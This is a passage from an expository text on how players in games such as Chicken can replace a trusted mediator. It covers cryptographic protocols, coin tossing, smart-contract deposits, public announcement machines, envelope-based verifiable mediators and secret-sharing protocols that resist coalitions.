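Two players can reach only averages of Nash equilibria by talking alone, because both receive every message. The proof relies on players being able to work out everything the conversation implies. If their computing power is limited, Bob can receive an encrypted copy of Alice's advice without learning what the advice is.

Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Player 1 picks a string of n bits and scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 2 sees the scrambled string and wins if she names the original. She always wins if she has unlimited time, because only one string produces the scrambled one, but she has practically no chance with a realistic computer and a large n.

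Dodis and colleagues adapt Nash equilibrium to players with limited computing power. In a computational Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter k, such as the length of the encryption keys. No other such program would raise her expected payoff by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. The definition has to ignore these tiny gains because a player could always guess an encryption key correctly by chance.

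### Disguised messages and proofs without secrets

The two drivers in Chicken need a form of encryption, such as the ElGamal scheme, that lets Bob disguise a message he can't read. In ElGamal, the players calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. Alice keeps a number x secret and publishes g and h = gˣ. Anyone can encrypt a message m for her by choosing a random r and sending the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ). Alice recovers m by dividing the second number by the xth power of the first.

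Bob can choose his own random number t and multiply the two parts of the pair by gᵗ and hᵗ. This gives a fresh encryption of the same m, with r + t in place of r. If he does this to one of several encryptions and sends it back, Alice can read the message but can't tell which of her encryptions he started from.

The drivers also need zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has encrypted and shuffled a list that both players know, and Bob wants to check that she didn't change the entries. She can make a second list by shuffling and disguising the first. Bob then tosses a coin and asks her either to decrypt the second list or to show how she made it from the first. Neither answer alone reveals the order of the first list. If Alice has changed an entry, she can't do both, so Bob catches her at least half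 the time. After 40 repetitions with new lists, her chance of escaping detection is below one in a trillion.

### Drawing the advice for Chicken

Dodis and colleagues combine these tools to draw a pair of actions from a list. For the mediator's outcome in Chicken, the list contains (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C). Suppose Alice's shuffle puts the pairs in this order:

| Row | Alice's action | Bob's action |
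|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | C | D |

1. Alice encrypts each action separately and sends Bob the shuffled list. She proves that it contains the three agreed pairs.
2. Bob picks a row at random, say row 1. He disguises the encryption of Alice's action in that row, sends it back, and proves that it came from the list.
3. Alice decrypts it and reads C. She then sends Bob his own action in every row, along with the random numbers she used to encrypt those actions.
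4. Bob encrypts the entry for row 1 again to check that it matches what he received at the start. He reads C.

Alice knows that Bob picked row 1 or row 3, but not which. Bob knows which row he picked, but the column he has seen is C, C, D, so Alice's action in row 1 could be either C or D. Each driver knows exactly as much as they would after a mediator's advice.

If Bob sent back the encryption without disguising it, Alice would recognise the row and learn his action too. Without the first proof, Alice could send three copies of (D, C). Without the second, Bob could encrypt a C himself with her public key, so that she always chickened out while he dared. With both proofs, neither player can influence the draw alone, as in a jointly controlled lottery.

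In a simpler version for players who follow the instructions but try to learn more than they should, Bob also sends back his own encrypted action with a secret random number added to it. Alice decrypts the sum, and Bob subtracts his number. Sending the whole column instead means Alice doesn't have to prove that she decrypted the sum correctly.

If the pairs should have unequal probabilities, the list can repeat some of them, like the list of tickets in Bárány's protocol. The exchange takes five messages, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the list.

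### What the theorem promises

The Chicken protocol is an example of secure computation, in which parties compute a function of their secret inputs and each learns only her own output. Halpern and Pass (2008) describe two requirements in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. A cheater must have no more influence on the result than she would with a trusted third party, and she must learn nothing that she couldn't work out from her own output. To show that a protocol meets both requirements, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that interacts only with the trusted third party and can do as much harm as the cheater.

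Dodis and colleagues prove that if secure two-party computation is possible, the players of a two-player game can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium without a mediator. They talk first and then act, and their strategies form a computational Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob can therefore expect 10/3 each in Chicken. Secure two-party computation is widely believed to be possible, but this is unproven because nobody has shown that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are hard.

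Urbano and Vila published a similar idea in 2002, also using computational complexity to replace the mediator. Teague later showed that this approach was flawed, according to Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*.

Secure computation alone isn't enough to prove the theorem. Cryptographers usually assume that one party is honest and the other may do anything, whereas both players here follow the protocol only if it benefits them. A player caught cheating can still choose her action in the game. Dodis and colleagues therefore add a punishment. If one player cheats or stops, the other chooses the strategy that holds the first player's payoff as low as possible, known as her minmax level.

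In a correlated equilibrium, a player expects at least her minmax level whatever advice she hears. Given her advice, she faces some mixture of the other player's actions and chooses her best reply to it, so she gets at least what she would get against the worst possible mixture. In Chicken, the minmax level is 1, while a driver who hears C expects 2.5.

### Stopping early

The players need a punishment even if the cryptography is perfect, because Alice reads her advice before Bob can read his. If they restarted whenever the protocol broke down, she could stop each time her advice was C and continue only when it was D, so she would always get 5.

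The same problem occurs in a simpler protocol, Blum's method for tossing a coin by telephone. Alice chooses a bit and sends Bob a commitment to it, an encrypted message that she can later open but can't change. Bob names a bit. Alice opens her commitment, and the two bits decide the result as in a jointly controlled lottery, except that the players don't have to speak simultaneously. But Alice knows the result as soon as Bob names his bit, and if she dislikes the result, she can refuse to open her commitment.

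Cleve proved in 1986 that some unfairness is unavoidable if a player must end up with a result even when the other stops. In any coin-tossing protocol with r rounds, one player can shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/r, so adding rounds can shrink the advantage but never remove it. Suppose each player always has a fallback bit to use if the other stops. Before the players exchange messages, their fallback bits are independent, and if each is fair, they agree half the time. At the end, they always agree. With two messages per round, at least one message must raise the probability of agreement by 1/(4r) or more. One player's fallback bit then reflects information about the result that the other's doesn't yet reflect, and she can exploit this by stopping when the result looks bad for her.

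Cleve's bound applies to parties who may do anything. Groce and Katz show that rational parties can compute any function fairly, provided they would strictly gain by computing it with a trusted third party. In a coin toss where one player wants heads and the other tails, the players can ensure fairness by agreeing that whoever quits the protocol early loses.

### Punishments that players would carry out

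Dodis and colleagues concede that their minmax punishment may be an empty threat, since it can hurt the punisher as well. The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires players to act optimally after every history of the game. Gradwohl and colleagues explain that this is too strict for cryptography because, for any particular encrypted message, some short program already contains the solution. No single realistic program can match all of these on every message, so no realistic strategy is optimal after every history.

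They therefore rule out only the failures to act optimally that serve as threats. In their definition, a player faces an empty threat if she would gain by departing from the plan, assuming that both players then continue in their own interest and without empty threats. A player may still fail to break a code, because that failure doesn't deter the other player from anything she would like to do.

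Their protocol uses Nash equilibria as punishments. For Chicken, it works as follows:

1. Alice commits to a random bit.
2. Bob names a random bit.
3. Alice opens her commitment. If the bits match, they play (D, C), and if they differ, they play (C, D).
4. If either player stops along the way, they play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

A driver who stops gets 1, and the other driver is willing to carry out the punishment because he gets 5 by doing so. The players toss several coins in parallel to choose among more equilibria.

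The method covers undominated averages of Nash equilibria, meaning that no other average of the same equilibria gives both players more. In Chicken, the method gives each driver 3, no more than a jointly controlled lottery does.

Hubáček and colleagues later found exactly which payoffs such punishments can support. Provided the necessary cryptography exists, two players can achieve a correlated equilibrium's payoffs without empty threats if and only if those payoffs come from a correlated equilibrium in which every piece of advice is worth at least as much to the player who hears it as her worst Nash equilibrium. The mediator's outcome in Chicken meets this condition, because the worst advice is worth 2.5 to a driver and her worst Nash equilibrium is worth 1. The drivers can therefore use secure computation to draw their advice, and punish anyone who quits the computation by playing the Nash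 equilibrium in which she chickens out.

### Games in which no protocol is enough

Their 2013 paper also proves that, for every number of actions per player from four upwards, there is a game with a correlated equilibrium that fails the test, as does every other equilibrium with the same payoffs. The proof takes a smaller game with a good correlated equilibrium and adds one action for each player. The game below is built the same way.

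| | Bob: P | Bob: Q | Bob: R | Bob: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: a** | 0, 0 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 11, 11 |
| **Alice: b** | 20, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 20 | 11, 11 |
| **Alice: c** | 10, 20 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |
| **Alice: d** | 11, 11 | 11, 11 | 11, 11 | 13, 13 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (d, S), which gives each player 13. A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among the six pairs in the first three rows and columns whose payoffs aren't 0, 0. Alice then expects about 13.67 and Bob expects 15, and both are willing to obey. But Alice expects only 11 when her recommendation is c. No Nash equilibrium gives her less than 13, so Bob has no credible way to make her comply.

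Choosing different probabilities doesn't help. Any correlated equilibrium that gives Alice more than 13 must sometimes recommend c, and c never gives her more than 12.

If Alice gets the advice c from a protocol, she can follow the instructions to the end and then send Bob everything she has seen, including that advice. The advice worked only because Bob was unsure what she had heard. Once he knows, and if neither player relies on empty threats, they must play a Nash equilibrium or an average of several. Here that means (d, S), which gives Alice 13 instead of 11.

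Hubáček and colleagues point out that this deviation defeats several obvious repairs. Giving Alice her advice first doesn't help if Bob has the bad advice, because he can reveal his information at the end. Releasing both pieces of advice bit by bit or using a fair protocol like Groce and Katz's doesn't help either, because the deviating player waits until both sides have their advice.

The result depends on players being able to talk after the protocol ends. Hubáček and colleagues think this is realistic, since a bidder in an auction, for example, may have plenty of time to talk before bidding. A mediator's advice could fail in the same way if the players talked after hearing it. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic model without this last conversation would allow more equilibria.

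### How much cryptography the players need

If players can make empty threats, the requirements depend on whether the outcome is an average of Nash equilibria. The table assumes that players take turns speaking.

| Outcome | What is enough for all such outcomes | What some of them require |
|---|---|---|
| **A single Nash equilibrium** | No communication | No communication |
| **Another average of Nash equilibria** | One-way functions | One-way functions |
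| **A payoff outside these averages** | Oblivious transfer | Oblivious transfer |

The scrambling function in the guessing game is a one-way function. Hubáček and colleagues show that achieving certain average payoffs can require such a function. In their game, two players must agree on who gets 4 and who gets 0. Any conversation that gives each player 2 on average can serve as a fair coin toss, and Impagliazzo and Luby had already shown that such a toss implies that one-way functions exist.

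Oblivious transfer is a stronger tool. In one version, a bit arrives half the time, and its sender doesn't learn whether it arrived. With suitable proofs of honest behaviour, oblivious transfer is enough for any secure two-party computation. Hubáček and colleagues prove that it is necessary in a version of Chicken where the best draw gives each driver 14. In that game, Bob knows that Alice heard C if he hears D, but he can't tell what she heard if he hears C. So when Alice hears C, she doesn't know whether Bob knows her advice, just as the sender doesn't know whether the bit arrived. Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that every payoff outside the averages requires oblivious transfer.

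Azar finds a similar requirement when one player wants to persuade another. In the earlier example, the investor hears "invest" whenever a project is sound and half the time when it isn't. If the project's promoter runs this scheme and sees each draw first, she can suppress the unfavourable ones, even if every signal she sends is verifiably correct. The investor therefore needs a certificate that the signal was drawn properly, and the promoter must not learn the signal. Azar proves that a technology for sending such signals is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation.

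### When computing costs something

A computational Nash equilibrium treats any program that runs in a reasonable time as free. Halpern and Pass instead subtract the cost of computing from a player's payoff. Suppose you win $2 for saying correctly whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer and get $1 for declining to answer. In ordinary game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer, however long the number is. In their model, declining is better once working out the answer costs more than $1.

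With such costs, several standard results no longer always hold. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, may have no equilibrium if randomising is costly. If your opponent randomises evenly, all three moves do equally well, so you save effort by always playing the same one, but then your opponent can beat you. The revelation principle can also fail, so the canonical mediator is no longer guaranteed to achieve everything that other mediators can.

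Replacing a mediator also becomes harder, because a protocol can change what players can compute with little effort. Halpern and Pass require a protocol to work in every game where players are willing to be honest with the mediator and follow its advice. In each of these games, players must also be willing to run the protocol honestly, even if computing lowers their payoffs. Under mild assumptions about payoffs, they prove that this requirement is equivalent to a strict form of secure computation, in which the simulator needs no more computing effort than the cheater it imitates.

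In Halpern and Pass's definition, privacy follows from incentives. If a protocol leaked something about Alice's input that saved Bob computing time, there would be a game in which Bob profited from the leak and Alice therefore refused to take part. The equivalence also means that assuming rational players doesn't make it easier to design protocols that work in every game. Halpern and Pass suggest that simpler protocols may be enough for particular kinds of players, such as those who dislike being caught cheating or prefer to compute less.

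### Deposits that a player can lose

If no threat within the game is credible, the players can stake money outside it. Cryptographers have used cryptocurrency deposits to encourage honest behaviour in secure computation, for example in online lotteries and poker. A player who stops early loses her deposit, and nobody has to hurt himself to punish her. In Chicken, if we measure payoffs in money, a deposit of more than 2.5 would be enough, because Alice expects 2.5 when she hears C and can get at most 5. Such a deposit wouldn't stop a player from finishing the protocol and then revealing her advice in private.

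Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, avoid that problem by making the advice public. Both players put deposits into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The contract announces a pair of actions. After the game, which the contract doesn't need to observe, each player reports whether the other complied, and the contract destroys the deposit of anyone reported for disobeying.

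In Chicken, the contract can announce (C, C) every time. Their formula sets each deposit at the highest payoff in the game, minus the lowest payoff the player could get by obeying, plus 1, which here is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. A driver who dares gains 1 but loses the deposit of 2, so both chicken out and get 4. No correlated equilibrium can give both players that much, but the contract penalizes disobedience, while a mediator only advises. The contract can announce only pairs of actions where no change would help one player without hurting the other. Otherwise, the players could agree to do something else and report that both had complied.

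The reports are the weak point, because a player neither gains nor loses when the contract destroys the other's deposit and so has no monetary reason to tell the truth. She could demand a payment for an honest report. This demand isn't credible by itself, since she might take the money and still file a false report, but she can make it credible with a second smart contract that costs her more than the payment if she breaks her word. Hubáček and Yeo show that their scheme is safe from this kind of extortion if every announced pair pays both players equally, assuming the players are identifiable, can go to court and start with no money beyond their deposits.

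## Public announcements, envelopes and ballot boxes

Cryptography hides each player's advice from the others only if their computing power is limited. Some simpler devices can hide it no matter how much computing power the players have, even though these devices only make public announcements or carry out every step in public view.

### One announcement for everybody

Lehrer (1996), in *Mediated Talk*, replaced the mediator with a machine that receives private messages and makes only public announcements, following a fixed, deterministic rule. The players could use the machine for as long as they liked. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, proved that one message from each player and one announcement are enough to produce any distribution of actions with rational probabilities.

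One of their tables produces the mediator's best draw in Chicken. Alice and Bob each pick 1, 2 or 3 at random and secretly send the number to the machine, which announces the word in the cell for those two numbers. The table also shows the resulting actions, with Alice's first.

| | Bob sends 1 | Bob sends 2 | Bob sends 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice sends 1** | sun (C, C) | sun (C, D) | moon (D, C) |
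| **Alice sends 2** | sun (D, C) | star (C, C) | star (C, D) |
| **Alice sends 3** | moon (C, D) | star (D, C) | moon (C, C) |

Alice chickens out if the announced word appears twice in her row, and dares if it appears once. Bob does the same with his column. Suppose Alice sends 1 and Bob sends 2, so the machine announces "sun". Alice finds "sun" twice in her row and chickens out. She knows that Bob either sent 1 and will chicken out too, or sent 2 and will dare. She is exactly as unsure about him as she would be after hearing C from a mediator. Bob finds "sun" once in his column, so he dares, knowing that Alice will chicken out.

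Every row and column contains each of the three action pairs once, so if Bob picks his number uniformly at random, each pair has probability 1/3 whichever number Alice sends. The same holds for Bob's number if Alice picks hers the same way. Neither player gains by ignoring the announcement, because the outcome is a correlated equilibrium. Lehrer and Sorin note that the procedure protects only against players who deviate alone.

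For other rational probabilities, they build larger tables out of Latin squares, grids in which every row is a shifted copy of the same list of symbols. Part of each player's message helps select a square and the rest helps select a cell in it, but no player learns which square the machine used. *A note on one-shot public mediated talk* (Di Tillio, 2004) showed that a minor change to the model covers irrational probabilities too.

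If players have private information, they can report their types along with their numbers, and the machine uses a different table for each combination of types. This method can achieve every communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational. The machine must keep the reported types secret, as it must keep the numbers secret in Chicken, but it no longer has to deliver private advice.

Lehrer and Sorin point out that a secret ballot is a device of this kind. Each committee member knows her own vote and the published result, so members who act on both will act in a correlated way. The theorem implies that a single round with a suitable counting rule can produce any correlation, so knowing that people communicate only through such a vote rules out very little about how they will behave.

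### A machine that doesn't depend on the game

The table for Chicken is built for one particular outcome, so players still have to worry about who designed it. *A Detail-free Mediator and the 3 Player Case* warns that a corrupt mediator can greatly influence a game, and proposes a transparent mediator that works the same way for every game and desired outcome.

Vida and Azacis (2013), in *A detail-free mediator*, let two players talk directly and use such a mediator repeatedly. They compare this to a conversation in which people can watch each other's faces. In any finite two-player game without private information, the Nash equilibrium payoffs with this kind of communication are approximately the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the original game. Gossner and Vieille had proved in 2001 that players cannot securely produce any correlation with this mediator alone. Vida and Azacis get a different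 result because their players can also talk to each other, record their messages to the mediator, and reveal them later.

### Messages that a player may not understand

Public talk can even work without a machine if players are unsure whether they understand each other. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) gives an example that uses a milder version of Chicken, in which a driver who chickens out alone gets 2 instead of 1. Ordinary talk can give each player at most 3.5 in this game.

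Pam is a physician and Leo a lawyer, and each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3. Each simultaneously sends one of two messages, chosen at random, in their own jargon, which creates a jointly controlled lottery over who dares. A player who understands the other's message follows the result, while one who doesn't can't tell who won and chickens out.

If Pam doesn't understand Leo, she expects him to chicken out with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Chickening out and daring then both give her 10/3 on average, so she is willing to chicken out. If she understands him and has lost the lottery, Leo will still dare with probability 2/3, so she prefers to chicken out. The three outcomes without a crash each have probability 1/3, and each player's expected payoff is 11/3, or about 3.67.

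Blume obtains every correlated equilibrium of Chicken with more elaborate conversations, including some in which players misunderstand a message without noticing. The method relies on the players really not knowing each other's language, and Blume assumes that they don't learn it during the conversation.

### Urns and envelopes

Ben-Porath took a more practical approach in *Correlation without Mediation* (1998). The two players in his model can talk and also exchange physical containers, which Vida and Forges describe as "urns or envelopes". Unlike talk, the containers can carry information that neither player has seen.

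His theorem covers correlated equilibria with rational probabilities, provided each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs in the original game and expects more from the correlated equilibrium than from her worst Nash equilibrium. The players can then get as close as they like to the desired distribution in a sequential equilibrium, so they don't rely on empty threats. Chicken meets these conditions, but the four-action game in which cryptography failed doesn't, because it has only one Nash equilibrium.

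### A mediator who works in full view

*Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, 2005) showed that players can securely compute any function with a ballot box, and that security can depend on the players' rationality instead of their honesty. *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) explains what players gain from this using a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

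If the auctioneer opens the bids in private, the bidders have to trust him completely. Someone who bids $1,000 and hears that the price is $999 can't tell whether anyone really bid $999. Opening the bids in public lets everyone check the result, but it also reveals every bid. Either problem may lead people to bid dishonestly or stay away. Izmalkov and colleagues replace the auctioneer with a verifiable mediator, who performs only public actions and never learns anything that should stay private.

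For Chicken, such a mediator can use envelopes and a shuffling machine. In front of the drivers, the mediator takes the action pairs (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), seals each action in its own small envelope, and puts each pair of envelopes into a larger one. The machine shuffles the three larger envelopes. The mediator destroys two of them unopened, opens the third, and gives Alice and Bob their small envelopes to read in private.

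The task is harder when the result depends on private reports. The mediator could lay out a grid of sealed envelopes, each containing the result for one pair of possible reports. Alice would secretly move the row for her report to the top, Bob would secretly move the column for his to the left, and the mediator would open the top-left envelope. But if each report is 150 bits long, the grid needs 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

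### Computing with sealed numbers

Izmalkov and colleagues avoid the grid by computing the result bit by bit. They represent each secret bit by five envelopes containing the numbers 1 to 5, in the order 12345 for 0 and 12453 for 1. Each order can also be read as a rule for moving numbers. For example, 12453 sends 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3, and leaves 1 and 2 in place.

The basic step finds the inverse of a secret order, meaning the order that undoes it, without revealing either. It works as follows:

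1. Publicly fill five helper envelopes with the numbers 1 to 5 in order.
2. Put the first secret envelope and the first helper envelope together into a larger envelope, and do the same with the other four pairs.
3. Shuffle the larger envelopes in the ballot box, a machine like those used for bingo.
4. Open the larger envelopes, and then open the secret envelopes inside them.
5. Rearrange the pairs so that the opened numbers run from 1 to 5. The helper envelopes, still sealed, now contain the inverse.

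Here is one possible run with a secret bit of 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret envelopes at the start (sealed)** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Helper envelopes at the start (sealed)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Secret envelopes after the shuffle (opened)** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Helper envelopes after the shuffle (sealed)** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Helper envelopes after rearranging (sealed)** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

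The result, 12534, sends 4 back to 3, 5 back to 4 and 3 back to 5. The players see only the opened numbers, 51342. The shuffle makes all 120 possible orders of these numbers equally likely whatever the secret was, so the players learn nothing about it.

The whole step takes 14 operations. A similar procedure computes the product of two secret orders, which is the order that results from applying them in turn. These tools are enough to build the logical operations of a computer. To compute a AND b, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, the mediator multiplies a, b, the inverse of a and the inverse of b, with certain fixed orders in between that come from a 1986 result by Barrington. If a is 0, it moves nothing, so b and its inverse cancel and the result is 0. Likewise, if b is 0, a and its inverse cancel. If both bits are 1, the terms don't cancel, and the fixed orders turn the product into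 12453.

Any function with finitely many inputs can be broken down into four steps: AND (309 operations), reversing a bit (56), copying a bit (30) and tossing a secret coin (7). The players hand over their reports in envelopes. The mediator performs the steps in public, then opens the envelopes that contain the result in front of everyone.

### What makes an implementation perfect

Izmalkov and colleagues call a procedure a perfect implementation of a game with a trusted mediator if it meets three conditions. Each player's strategies must correspond one to one with her strategies in the mediated game, and corresponding choices must lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Every group of players must learn exactly what it would have learned with the mediator. The number of physical operations must be at most a fixed multiple of the number of logical steps needed to compute the outcome.

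The two games are then identical except for the names of the strategies, so they have the same equilibria, including any bad ones. The protocols of Bárány, Gerardi and others may add new equilibria and, since players send each other many messages, new chances to collude. With the ballot box, players submit their envelopes simultaneously and then do nothing until the result appears, so they can't use the procedure to signal to each other.

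Ordinary secure computation fails this standard. In one version, a colluding majority can force any result without being noticed. Another version prevents this, but it assumes limited computing power and may let only a cheater learn the result.

A player could put the wrong numbers in her envelopes. If they aren't an ordering of 1 to 5 (22233, for example), the mediator will notice when opening the envelopes in the inverse step. To catch a valid ordering that stands for neither 0 nor 1, the mediator makes copies of it, reverses the bit in one copy, shuffles it with an unchanged copy and opens both. An honest player's envelopes always produce one 0 and one 1, in random order, so nobody learns her bit. If the check fails, the procedure stops and identifies the cheater, who could be fined. Strictly speaking, the mediated game must therefore also let players abort.

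The 2010 theorem covers only results that everyone sees, such as the winner and price in an auction, but mediators who give advice need private results. The random numbers made public during the inverse step are also a problem. They don't matter once an auction is over, but players who still have to act could use them as a public coin and reach equilibria that the mediated game doesn't have. Izmalkov and colleagues addressed both problems in *Verifiably Secure Devices* (2008), with private results and a public record that contains no randomness. They report that this version achieves correlated equilibrium perfectly.

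### Thousands of envelopes in one room

An obvious objection is that the procedure takes too many operations. For two players with 150-bit reports and a function that takes 300 logical steps, the formula in *Perfect Implementation* gives a maximum of 138,000 operations, which would take 16 days without a break at ten seconds each. Izmalkov and colleagues reply that they haven't tried to minimise the number, and that it grows only in proportion to the length of the computation and the reports. This makes the procedure possible in principle, unlike the grid, but still inconvenient.

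The players also have to be in the same room. Izmalkov and colleagues respond that any method with envelopes requires this, because players must be able to see that nobody opens an envelope early. They add that meeting in person is the best way to make sure everyone knows the result and knows that the others know it. Someone who receives it by email can't be sure that the others received the same message.

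Finally, the players have to trust the shuffling machine. Lotteries and casinos already rely on such machines, and Izmalkov and colleagues argue that trusting one is much easier than trusting a mediator to compute correctly, work in private, erase every trace and stay silent for life. But their proofs also assume that all envelopes of the same size look identical. If Alice could recognise one of the larger envelopes after a shuffle, she would learn which number had been in that position of Bob's secret order, and nobody watching would notice.

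## Protocols that withstand coalitions and faulty players

Players on a network can't pass envelopes across a table, so they have to rely on messages again. The protocols that let four or five players reach a mediator's outcome by talking protect them against only one cheater at a time. In Bárány's protocol, Alice and Bob could share what they know to work out which ticket was drawn, and so learn everyone's recommendation. In Gerardi's protocol, two lying senders outvote an honest one.

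*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) examines how many players it takes to replace a mediator when some of them collude and others behave unpredictably.

### Colluders and unpredictable players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a game in which two players can gain by deviating together from a Nash equilibrium. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In all other cases, everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. But any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

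An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off, even if they talk among themselves and pool their private information. The mediator's outcome in Chicken is not 2-resilient, because the drivers could agree to chicken out and get 4 each instead of 10/3. The deviation counts even though each driver would then be tempted to dare. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston had proposed a weaker test, which counts only deviations that the coalition's own members would stick to.

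Abraham and colleagues also use a stronger version, in which a coalition can't make even one of its members better off. This version suits networks where one person may have hijacked several computers and doesn't care what happens to their owners.

Resilience doesn't protect players who stick to the plan when others deviate. In another of Halpern's games, a group of players bargains, and each gets 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, since nobody can get more than 2. But if one player leaves for no good reason, everyone else gets 0 instead of 2.

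A study of the file-sharing network Gnutella found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of hosts provided nearly half of the responses. Sharing uses bandwidth and risks a lawsuit, so a designer who assumed ordinary self-interest would not have expected those hosts to share anything. They may enjoy providing music to others. Other players may act unexpectedly because their computers are faulty or because they have misunderstood the game.

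An equilibrium is t-immune if nobody who follows it is worse off when up to t other players do something else, whatever their reasons. The bargaining equilibrium is not even 1-immune. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines the two requirements. Let σ be the recommended strategies, T any set of up to t players, and K any separate coalition of up to k. Suppose the players in T follow some other plan τ. Then

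- u(σ, with T playing τ) ≥ u(σ) for every player outside T, and
- no joint plan for K and T gives every member of K more than u(σ, with T playing τ).

A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. For any larger k or t, many games have no robust equilibrium, but a mediator can sometimes create one. Halpern's example is Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in computer science. A general wants to attack or retreat, and up to t of the n soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. All loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must be his. A mediator solves the problem by asking the general and passing his answer to everyone. Without one, a disloyal general can tell different soldiers different things.

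### Splitting a secret into shares

To replace a mediator, the players need to carry out its calculations without letting any small group read or change them. Shamir's secret sharing makes this possible by hiding a number in a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 4, and the players calculate with remainders after division by 11. The person who knows the secret picks a random slope, say 3, and gives player x the value 4 + 3x. The table shows the four players' shares of this secret and of a second secret, 6, hidden in the line 6 + 2x.

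| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares of 4** | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| **Shares of 6** | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum of the two shares** | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Player 1 cannot learn anything about the first secret from her share of 7, because each of the 11 possible secrets has exactly one slope that would give her a 7. Two players can combine their shares to find the slope, 10 − 7 = 3, and then the secret, 7 − 3 = 4.

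The last row lies on the line 10 + 5x, so the players now hold shares of 4 + 6 = 10, although none of them knows any of the three numbers. They can also multiply secrets, but this requires more messages. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any calculation the mediator could perform.

Now suppose the players put their shares of the secret 4 together, and player 3 claims to hold a 6 instead of a 2. The line 4 + 3x still fits three of the four shares, and no other line fits more than two, so the others can correct the lie. Without player 4, each pair of shares would fit a different line, with secrets of 4, 2 and 7, and the honest players couldn't tell which was right.

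To keep a secret from d people, the players need a polynomial of degree d, which takes d + 1 shares to reconstruct. A wrong polynomial of that degree can agree with the right one at no more than d points, so it fits at most d honest shares and d false ones. The right polynomial fits all n − d honest shares, so it is certain to fit more shares than any wrong one if n − d > 2d, or n > 3d. The k colluders and t unpredictable players may work together, so d = k + t, and the players can replace the mediator if n > 3k + 3t.

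Geffner and Halpern, in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), describe a complete protocol for coalitions of up to k players:

1. Each player splits her type and a random number into shares, and gives everyone a share of each. The players check that the shares fit a single polynomial.
2. They use the shares to add up the random numbers, as in a jointly controlled lottery, so no coalition can bias the draw. From this draw and the types, they compute shares of every player's recommended action.
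3. Everyone sends Alice their shares of her recommendation, and does the same for the other players.
4. Alice corrects any errors and reads her action.

### How many players it takes

Smaller groups can suffice if players have another way to stop cheating, such as a punishment strategy. If all but m players carry it out, each of the other m players gets less than in the equilibrium, whatever those m do. The designer must know the payoffs of the players the punishment is meant to deter.

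With such a threat, the group only needs to detect the colluders' lies, not correct them, so a colluder can at most make her own share unusable. The group still needs k + t + 1 good shares, plus k more to allow for unusable shares and two more for each of the t errors it has to correct, for a total of 2k + 3t + 1 players.

Players can also use cryptography or a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. A public-key infrastructure, a trusted list of keys, lets them check who signed each message. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give the thresholds for all these cases and prove that they are the best possible. In an approximate copy of the mediator, a player gains at most some small amount ε by deviating.

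| Players must outnumber | What they also need | What they can achieve | Smallest group if k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest group if k = 1, t = 1 | What is impossible in some games at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3k + 3t** | Nothing, and payoffs may be unknown | Exact copy, with a time limit | 4 | 7 | Doing without known payoffs, a punishment or unlimited time |
| **2k + 3t** | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exact copy, with no time limit | 3 | 6 | Even an approximate copy by these means |
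| **2k + 2t** | Broadcast | Approximate copy | 3 | 5 | Even an approximate copy by broadcast |
| **k + 3t** | Cryptography | Approximate copy, in a time that may depend on payoffs | 2 | 5 | Even an approximate copy by cryptography alone |
| **k + t** | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate copy, in a time that may depend on payoffs | 2 | 3 | (Everyone might deviate) |

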